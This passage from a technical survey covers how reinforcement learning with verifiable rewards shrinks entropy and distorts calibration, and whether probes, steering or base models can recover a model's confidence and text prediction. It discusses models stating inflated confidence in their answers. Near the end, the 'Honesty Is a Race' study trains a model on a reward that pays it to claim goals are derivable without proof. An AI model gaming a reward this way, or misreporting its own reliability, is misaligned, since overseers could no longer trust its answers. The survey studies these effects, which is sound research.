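| 0.5 | 83.9% | 63.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 69.7% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The penalty preserves calibration only to the extent that it prevents the model from earning more reward.

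Anyone who knows the rewards and β can recover the base model's probabilities from the trained model's. At β = 0.1, the trained model's log odds are 4.85, and subtracting 4 leaves 0.85, the log odds of 70/30. This is redundant here because the rewards already contain the 70%. It is more useful when the rewards and the base probabilities measure different things, such as helpfulness and frequency in text.

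The inversion becomes more sensitive to errors in the reward estimate as β shrinks. Suppose someone estimates the difference in reward as 0.41 instead of 0.40. At β = 0.1, they would compute a base probability of 68%, which is close enough. At β = 0.01, the same error gives 46%. At β = 0, the inversion is impossible, because every reference model that gives A any probability leads to the same optimal policy. Many RLVR experiments set β to zero, including the three that this section describes in most detail.

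### How entropy falls during training

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 12 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The algorithm makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect.

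Whether a step lowers the entropy depends on which answers gain. Extra probability for an answer that is already likely concentrates the distribution, while extra probability for a rare answer spreads it out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive an approximate formula for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable score for every action:

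change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

Here η is the step size, A(a) is the advantage of action a, and the covariance is over actions sampled from the policy. Entropy falls when likely actions tend to have high advantages.

In the example, the average reward at p = 0.7 is 0.58, so A's reward is 0.12 above average and B's is 0.28 below. Because the more likely answer also earns the higher reward, entropy falls from the first step. If the model had started with only 30% on A, its entropy would have risen from 0.88 bits to 1 bit, when A and B were equally likely, before falling to zero.

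A calibrated base model therefore starts to lose entropy immediately, because its more likely answers are correct more often. Petrenko and colleagues note that this happens even if the algorithm samples new answers for every update, which avoids some other causes of collapse. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout, closely tracked the fall in entropy, and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

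Without a penalty, the model's final odds can still depend on the base odds if training stops early. In natural policy gradient, an idealized version of the algorithm, every step adds the same amount to the log odds of A over B. Once the steps have added a total of 4, the model gives A a probability of 99.2%, the same as it would with a penalty of β = 0.1. Longer training corresponds to a smaller β. In a real run, the effective β is unknown and may differ between prompts.

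Higher confidence can also spread to text outside the training prompts. Tomihari traces this to the network's internal representations, which point in similar directions for different texts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 means identical directions). An update that makes a token more likely after one text therefore tends to make it more likely after others.

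### Does higher accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and programming problems. With nothing to protect it, entropy fell to nearly zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

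with a and b fitted to the model and its training data. For example, if a were 0.2 and b were 0.65, accuracy would be 11% at an entropy of 1 nat, 32% at 0.5 nats and 45% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling. Using only the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve.

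Cui and colleagues conclude that a model gains reward by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left. Their curve relating accuracy to entropy fits impressively well, but the fit alone cannot establish this conclusion. Without intervention, accuracy rises as entropy falls during training, so the two would lie on some curve even if neither limited the other. A better test is to intervene to keep entropy high and see whether this lowers accuracy.

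The paper includes such a test, which relies on the fact that a few tokens dominate the covariance. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. One of the paper's methods, KL-Cov, penalizes changes only on the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of them in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion one. Compared with ordinary GRPO, entropy stayed more than ten times as high, and average accuracy on seven math tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% in the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% in the larger one. The predicted ceiling therefore describes ordinary training runs, not how good the model can become. Cui and colleagues say that the law may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns.

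Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, sampling 16 answers to each and using no KL penalty. In one run, they measured the model's entropy before training on 1,000 of the prompts and got 0.366. Whenever entropy fell below that level during training, they added an entropy bonus and kept increasing it until entropy recovered. They also tried training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

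The table averages five math tests, with 64 answers per question. The last column averages a programming test and an instruction-following test, neither of which resembled the training data.

| Training | Final entropy | Math accuracy | Math pass@64 | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 19.0% |
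| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| GRPO, entropy held up | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 18.7% |

In the run with the bonus, math accuracy rose by 25 points although entropy ended only slightly below its starting level, so most of what GRPO taught this model did not depend on entropy collapse. But keeping entropy up brought little benefit over ordinary GRPO and hurt programming, where accuracy was 6.3%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO with four updates per batch. The last two rows have nearly the same math accuracy, although their entropies differ by a factor of 60. They also show that most of the collapse comes from reinforcing successful answers, since training only on unsuccessful ones increased entropy.

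Later results also suggest that entropy does not reliably predict accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and finds that their ranking by entropy does not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with the best result of 77.2% at that size. Clip-Cov, the other method that Cui and colleagues proposed, is meant to protect entropy, but the larger model's accuracy under it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered.

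### Entropy and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues also tested whether lower entropy goes with worse calibration. They trained four copies of the model that differed only in the coefficient on entropy in the training objective. A coefficient of −0.001 penalized entropy, 0 removed the entropy term, and 0.001 and 0.002 rewarded entropy. For each copy, they compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong answers.

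Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Overconfidence and entropy collapse were both greatest in the copy trained with an entropy penalty, followed by ordinary GRPO, the copy with the smaller entropy bonus, and the copy with the larger one. Because the copies differed only in the entropy coefficient, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation within a single run would be.

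However, log probabilities per token do not directly measure calibration. Training more than doubled the model's math accuracy, so its confidence should have risen too, and these figures do not show how much of the rise was excessive. The narrowing gap is more relevant to discrimination, but the averages can move closer together without worsening separation if the probabilities within each group also become less spread out.

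### Clipping, repeated updates and rounding

Some of the entropy loss comes from details of the algorithm that have little to do with the reward. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. It limits how far they change the model by clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one batch, while one with 80% can rise to 96%. The upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens in successful answers, whose rise would increase entropy.

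When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, the model's entropy ended at 0.54, compared with about 0.02 under the default limits. Math accuracy was 44.0%, close to the default result. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. Genuine rewards also reduced entropy independently of clipping, but random rewards did not. The paper attributes this to training suppressing wrong lines of reasoning, so better clipping can counteract the loss of entropy but does not remove its cause.

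Reusing a batch for several updates makes entropy fall faster. In the table above, going from one update per batch to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018, while math accuracy rose by less than a point.

Petrenko and colleagues found another cause in the software. Common training programs round log probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the ratio. This makes the ratio slightly too high on average, because equal errors up and down do not cancel after exponentiation. An error of +0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.105 and an error of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.905, which average to 1.005. Tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. Computing the ratio at full precision fixes this.

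The more traditional remedies are harder to use. When Cui and colleagues added a fixed entropy bonus, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy, as expected from the formula for the optimum.

### Paying the model for calibration

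A reward for correctness alone does not depend on any confidence that the model writes down. A right answer earns 1 whether it comes with "I am 60% sure" or "I am 100% sure". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

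R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². In the 70/30 example, answering A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.40, and answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its confidence honestly. The proof requires a bounded score, and log loss is unbounded. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

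But RLCR does not restore the lost entropy. The optimal policy in the example still answers A every time, and the 70% appears in the written confidence instead of in the probability of answering A.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets of factual, scientific and math questions.

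| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's calibration errors, 37% and 46%, equal the share of answers it got wrong, as we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's because its accuracy had risen, which made the same high confidence less excessive. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, although base models are usually well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by agreement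 among samples.

RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point, but its error of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the RLVR model that instruction reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without it. When Damani and colleagues trained on math problems instead, RLCR reduced the error on math from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy.

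Later experiments found that RLCR reduced accuracy more. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, previously distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on math problems. RLVR reached 59.5% accuracy on math with an ECE of 0.35, and RLCR reached 52.1% with an ECE of 0.29. Their own method asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalizes high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right. This method recovered part of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.7%, and lowered the ECE to 0.25. DCPO, another 2026 method, trains the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately because, as Sarfati and colleagues explain, the updates for accuracy and for calibration can conflict.

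A calibration reward can also have no effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's. Over 437 steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned. SFT from the same checkpoint reached an ECE of 0.031, so the model was able to state better-calibrated confidence.

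*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If the model writes 90% or 95% every time, training can't reinforce an answer with 60% because none is sampled. The signal from a single answer is also noisy, since the outcome is either 0 or 1. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the stated confidence with the success rate of a group of sampled answers. If five of eight are right, the target is 62.5%.

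### Which losses does the objective require?

Rewarding correctness doesn't favor one solution over another that works just as well. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X in 50% of its attempts and by method Y in 30%, and fails in the other 20%. If both methods always work, the expected reward doesn't depend on how the successful attempts divide between them. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of X to Y at exactly 5 to 3, because their rewards are equal.

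An actual training step can still favour the more common method. The average reward is 0.8, so X and Y both have an advantage of 0.2. But in the simplified policy that Cui and colleagues analyse, an ordinary policy-gradient step changes each method's score in proportion to its advantage times its probability. That product is 0.10 for X and 0.06 for Y, so X becomes more likely relative to Y. Chance adds to the effect, because a method that the model uses 5% of the time is missing from about two thirds of groups of eight samples, and its probability falls whenever training reinforces the others. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies this bias towards whatever the model happened to sample as a cause of collapse in RLVR.

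The objective itself therefore accounts for one kind of loss. When a model remains uncertain about a question, maximizing the reward for single answers means giving up the less likely ones, so its answer probabilities stop matching how often it is right. A KL penalty can limit this, but only by lowering the success rate. Whether equally good solutions disappear depends on the algorithm and its settings, which developers can change, and so does much of the speed and depth of entropy collapse. Overconfidence in the model's written estimates is also avoidable in principle, because a correctness reward neither encourages nor discourages it. Adding a calibration term often reduces this overconfidence, with a modest loss of accuracy.

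## Does the trained model still know how likely it is to be right?

A model that maximizes reward gives its best answer every time, whether that answer is right 70% or 95% of the time. Its answers no longer show how likely they are to be right, but the model may still represent that likelihood internally. Researchers have tried to recover it by rescaling the model's probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, reading its activations, and altering its activations or weights. The more a method adds, the harder it is to tell whether the recovered confidence came from the model or from the method.

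### Rescaling and asking

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a temperature of 2.5 fixed most of the problem. Temperature rescaling divides the scores that the model converts into probabilities by a constant T. With two options, this divides the log odds by T, so at T = 2.5 a probability of 97% becomes 80%, and one of 80% becomes 64%.

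The formula for the KL penalty in the previous section suggests why a single number can largely restore calibration. With β = 0.1 and rewards equal to the success rates, training turns calibrated probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% into 92%, 99.2% and 99.996%. Dividing the log odds by 5.5 turns these back into 61%, 71% and 86%. Training raised the log odds most where they were already highest, so the confidences kept their order and only their scale changed. Finding the 5.5, however, requires questions with known answers.

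Rescaling also works on more recent chat models. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on free-text trivia questions, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. Fitting a temperature to labelled answers reduced the ECE from 0.17–0.34 to 0.02–0.09.

Asking a model for its confidence requires no labels or access to its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in their output was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

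Reasoning models are harder to repair in either way. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. After the model had finished reasoning, the probabilities of its answer tokens only weakly predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.64), and adjusting the temperature cannot add the missing information. The model's stated confidence was a better predictor (AUROC 0.83) but was too high, with an ECE of 0.18 on TriviaQA and an average of 0.54 on three harder sets of factual questions. As a possible reason, the paper cites Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence is much better at predicting whether a model will submit an answer or abstain than whether the answer is right.

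Commercial models are also poorly calibrated. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved math problems. Solving the problems first improved the combined ECE from 0.29 to 0.21 and the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.77. Even then, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points.

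### Reading confidence from the activations

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer will turn out to be right. Sarfati and colleagues trained such probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability.

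On 3,020 forecasts (ten for each of 302 questions), the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true only 44% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from sources outside its training data, but by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.064 on Sky Sports questions and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

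The model remained overconfident even though the prompt announced a reward based on the Brier score, which favors honest confidence estimates. This reward is the RLCR reward from the previous section minus a constant. Sampling at a higher temperature did not reduce the overconfidence either. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.6, the ten answers to a question agreed less, but the average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%.

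Probes were also better calibrated than stated confidence in models without special training in forecasting. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.054 with a probe and 0.287 with stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 with a probe and 0.255 with stated confidence. In five instruction-tuned open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, Kale found that the best probe lowered the ECE after answering by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic puzzles, but only 0.06 in math.

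### Where the calibrated scale comes from

A calibrated probe is not enough to show that these models contain accurate estimates of their chances of being right that they fail to report. The probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and those marks alone can make it calibrated. A logistic probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations and σ converts any number into a probability, and training minimizes log loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, which means Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe's average confidence therefore equals the model's accuracy on the probe's training data, whatever the activations contain.

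A probe that learned nothing from the forecaster's activations would give every forecast a confidence of about 37%, the model's overall accuracy, and its ECE would be close to zero. A low ECE is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about how likely each forecast is to be right.

Sarfati and colleagues' comparison of probe designs supports this objection. One design, which takes a weighted average of the activations over the text, separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the design they chose, but it was persistently overconfident. Both designs read the same network, so the difference in calibration must come from the probes.

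Discrimination is better evidence because it depends on the order of the confidences, not their scale. The forecaster's probe separated good forecasts from bad ones no better than the model's stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Someone with the same labels could get much of the probe's improvement without looking inside the network, by reading 93% as 70% and 75% as 44%. This suggests that the main problem with the stated probabilities was a distorted scale rather than missing information, at least on the main test set. On Al Jazeera questions, their AUROC fell to 0.587, so rescaling them would not have helped much.

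Rescaling cannot restore lost discrimination, and the narrower gap that Jin and colleagues found between the probabilities of right and wrong answers may partly reflect such a loss. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found a clearer case in stated confidence. Models wrote only a handful of different values and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. An untrained base model already did this, and neither ordinary RLVR nor training with a calibration reward spread the values out.

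Qwen3-14B seems to have information that its stated confidence leaves out. The table compares several confidence estimates reported in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. The rescaled stated confidence replaces each value with the accuracy observed for such values on TriviaQA and preserves their order. The probe also used labels only from TriviaQA. The last two columns average the three harder question sets, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

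| Source of confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Harder sets ECE | Harder sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.056 | 0.814 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling did as well as the probe on ECE, as the objection predicts. But the probe had a higher AUROC, which shows that the activations contain extra information.

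The probe also stayed well calibrated on harder questions. Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time on TriviaQA but only 27% of the time on EntityQuestions, where the probe's ECE was 0.014. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the probe's average confidence there was within 1.4 percentage points of 27%. The probe could not have learned to go that low from the TriviaQA labels alone, so some signal in the activations must have dropped along with the model's knowledge.

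The exact figure is partly due to luck. Among the 40 probe settings that did about equally well on TriviaQA validation data, the worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open, still much lower than the ECE of the stated confidence (0.529 and 0.436). The probe's ranking of answers transferred to competition math but its probability scale did not, so the scale holds at best across similar kinds of question.

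### What the probe detects

The signal mostly indicates which questions the model can answer. Among several answers to the same question, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. The probe also missed consistent errors. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's confidence averaged 0.67.

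A probe may predict correctness by estimating how difficult each question is, which is not necessarily self-knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a second language model, fine-tuned to read only the visible text, predicted correctness across questions about as well as a probe of the hidden states. Simpler properties of the text do not predict correctness as well. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), word counts and lengths predicted whether a revised answer was right with an AUROC of 0.585, not far above chance. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a classifier that combined reasoning length, signs of hesitation, stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe.

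Perhaps the best evidence that the forecaster's probe tracks the model's own judgement comes from an experiment in which Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases, removing an article noticeably changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time.

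### Making the model say it

If the activations contain this information, it should be possible to get the model to state it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did this without changing the weights. They computed the average difference between a model's activations when it expressed high confidence and when it expressed low confidence, and used this as a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers it.

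For each question, a probe estimated the model's chance of success, and the researchers added enough of the vector to bring the stated confidence to that level. On math problems, this reduced the ECE of three models from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11. The researchers again used labelled questions to set the scale, this time by adjusting the probe's estimates.

They also found that in a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the direction in activation space that best predicted the model's accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted its stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). The accuracy probe's readings still correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate over repeated attempts. So the mismatch between what a model represents and what it writes already exists before post-training, and pretraining doesn't necessarily teach a model to describe its own accuracy in numbers.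 Damani and colleagues likewise found that a base model stated its confidence poorly.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also trains the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, scored them with the probe, and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. A second model discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

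The resulting model stated its confidence with an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.113 on the harder sets, compared with 0.178 and 0.542 for the original. Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses without changing the numbers left the ECE on the harder sets at 0.522. Starting from the reasoning model instead of the base model gave 0.135, so the reasoning model can learn to state calibrated confidence nearly as well as the base model.

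One comparison in this study is directly relevant to the objection about labels. Another copy of the model learned to state the share of the 20 answers that were right, which is a closer estimate of the model's accuracy on each training question than the probe gives. Yet this copy did worse on the harder sets, with an ECE of 0.227. The researchers then combined the accuracy-based ranking of the training examples with the probe's values, which hardly changed the ECE on the harder sets (from 0.228 to 0.233). Combining the probe's ranking with the accuracy-based values lowered it to 0.145. The useful part of the probe's signal was therefore its ranking, the part that depends on the activations. The researchers suggest that the model can learn this ranking because its hidden states already encode it, whereas it has to memorize the rest of the variation in accuracy question by question.

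### Comparing a model with its own descendant

Most of these experiments examine finished models. The forecaster study did not probe the model before its forecasting training, and Kale tested only instruction-tuned versions. These experiments show that trained models contain information about their own reliability, but researchers need to take the same measurement before and after reinforcement learning to tell whether it reduced that information.

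Tan and colleagues made such a comparison without any correctness labels. They first gave the trained model's answers to its base model and used the average probability it assigned to their tokens as a measure of confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.173 to 0.031. They then tried to avoid running the full base model on each answer. They fitted a linear map from the trained model's last hidden states to the base model's on the same text, and passed the result through the base model's output layer.

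| Model | Own confidence | Linear map | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

The map achieved between 88% and 98% of the improvement that the base model gave. This is evidence that most of the base model's confidence in these answers survives post-training in a form that a linear transformation can recover. The objection about labels doesn't apply, since the map was trained without information about which answers were right. But the map was trained on the base model's hidden states and uses its output layer, so the scale comes from the base model. The method is also limited by the base model's calibration. On Natural Questions, the base version of Llama still had an ECE of 0.25 when it scored the post-trained model's answers, and that error carried over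 to the map.

The base-model approach has done less well on reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested it on five Qwen3 models. On every dataset, the approach did worse than measuring how often the model's own samples agree. A base model may be poor at assessing answers that follow from reasoning it would not have generated.

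In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what reinforcement learning does to an internal signal. They gave a model facts and rules and asked it to decide whether a goal followed from them. They deliberately rewarded it for answering "derivable" without a proof. When the reward for a correct "underivable" was too low, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

They had fitted a probe to the starting model's activations before this training, and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed in this way. The probe's scores still separated derivable from underivable goals, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scale of the scores had shifted, as in the temperature example, so the original cutoff classified 55–98% of the underivable goals as derivable.

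This probe detects whether a claim is true, which is generally different from how likely the model is to be right. But this model almost always gives the same verdict, so whether the claim is true nearly determines whether the verdict is right, and the probe was therefore separating the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The starting model was a 3-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on the task. The puzzles have definite answers, so it remains open whether a graded probability, such as 70%, would survive training as well as a yes or no.

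Several other before-and-after comparisons found little change, but the models themselves had not always changed much:

- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed 13 checkpoints of an RLVR run with probes for planted reasoning mistakes. The AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, while accuracy rose by only 3.3 points.
- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's safety probe to descendants trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its performance changed by at most 0.002, but the activations were almost identical to the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so the paper itself draws no conclusion from this.
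- Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements is very similar in base and post-trained models. Changes in the neurons that regulate the spread of next-token probabilities did not explain the difference in confidence.

Sarfati and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with a copy they trained on math using DCPO, which rewards calibration as well as correctness. The original seems to have been the released chat model, which had already been through reinforcement learning. On competition problems, separate probes for the two versions had AUROCs of 0.894 before DCPO training and 0.929 after it. They caution that the probe's training data overlapped with the model's, so the similar results do not show that the representation stayed the same.

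Researchers could settle this question by fitting a correctness probe to a true base model and testing it throughout a long RLVR run with an ordinary correctness reward. They would also need a second probe, refitted at each checkpoint, because *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the performance of fixed and refitted probes can diverge during post-training. If only the fixed probe fails, the information may have moved to another direction in the activations. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer find it. The researchers would have to test the base and trained models on the same set of answers, because training changes which questions the model gets right. Otherwise, a lower AUROC could simply mean that the remaining mistakes are harder to detect.

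## Can the original text predictor be recovered?

Much of a trained model's confidence in its own answers can be recovered. Predicting what people will write is a different ability, and there is better evidence that post-training damages it. Researchers usually measure this ability by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token (in nats), where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

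### What post-training does to perplexity

Li and colleagues made the first direct test in 2024. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with post-trained versions (Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 and an OLMo chat model) on nine collections of text:

- typical pretraining text from Wikipedia, the web crawl C4 and arXiv papers
- BBC news stories and arXiv papers that appeared after the models were built
- Humpback, a set of instructions with answers
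- three sets of conversations with assistants (OASST1 and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data)

The post-trained models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. This is unsurprising for Wikipedia text, but the gap also appeared on the instruction and chat data, which resemble what such models train on. Preference training teaches a model to write the reply people like best, and the replies in real chats are often not the ones people would like best.

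*Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports a perplexity of 12.66 for Llama 2 7B and 17.04 for its chat version on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The chat version's predictions are therefore worse by 0.43 bits per token.

Li and colleagues tested whether a higher perplexity comes only from overconfidence, which rescaling the probabilities could fix, or also from worse ranking of the possible tokens. They used the Shannon game, which ignores probabilities and counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. On the last words of narrative passages, the average number of wrong guesses rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 in the chat model for Llama 2 7B, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for Llama 2 70B. Changing the temperature cannot repair this, because it doesn't change the order of the tokens. The 70B chat model still got the word right almost as often as its base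 model (66.5% against 67.6%), which suggests that its ranking got worse mainly among the less likely candidates.

The damage is also uneven across kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) sorts words into groups with similar contexts and looks for groups where one model predicts better than another. Llama 2 7B Chat's perplexity was more than 4 points higher than its base model's, but the chat model predicted better in 17 of the 26 groups where the method found a difference, including narrative style and web markup. The base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting.

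None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants and had no checkpoint after SFT alone. They call all their post-trained models RLHF models, although Tülu 2 used DPO for its preference training. In *BehaviorBox*, an OLMo model trained with DPO had a perplexity nearly 3 points above its base model's, so prediction can get worse without reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. SFT probably contributes too, but these comparisons don't show how much.

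### Asking a trained model to predict people

A chat model may predict human writing badly only because it defaults to writing as an assistant. If so, prompting it to write as someone else should improve its predictions.

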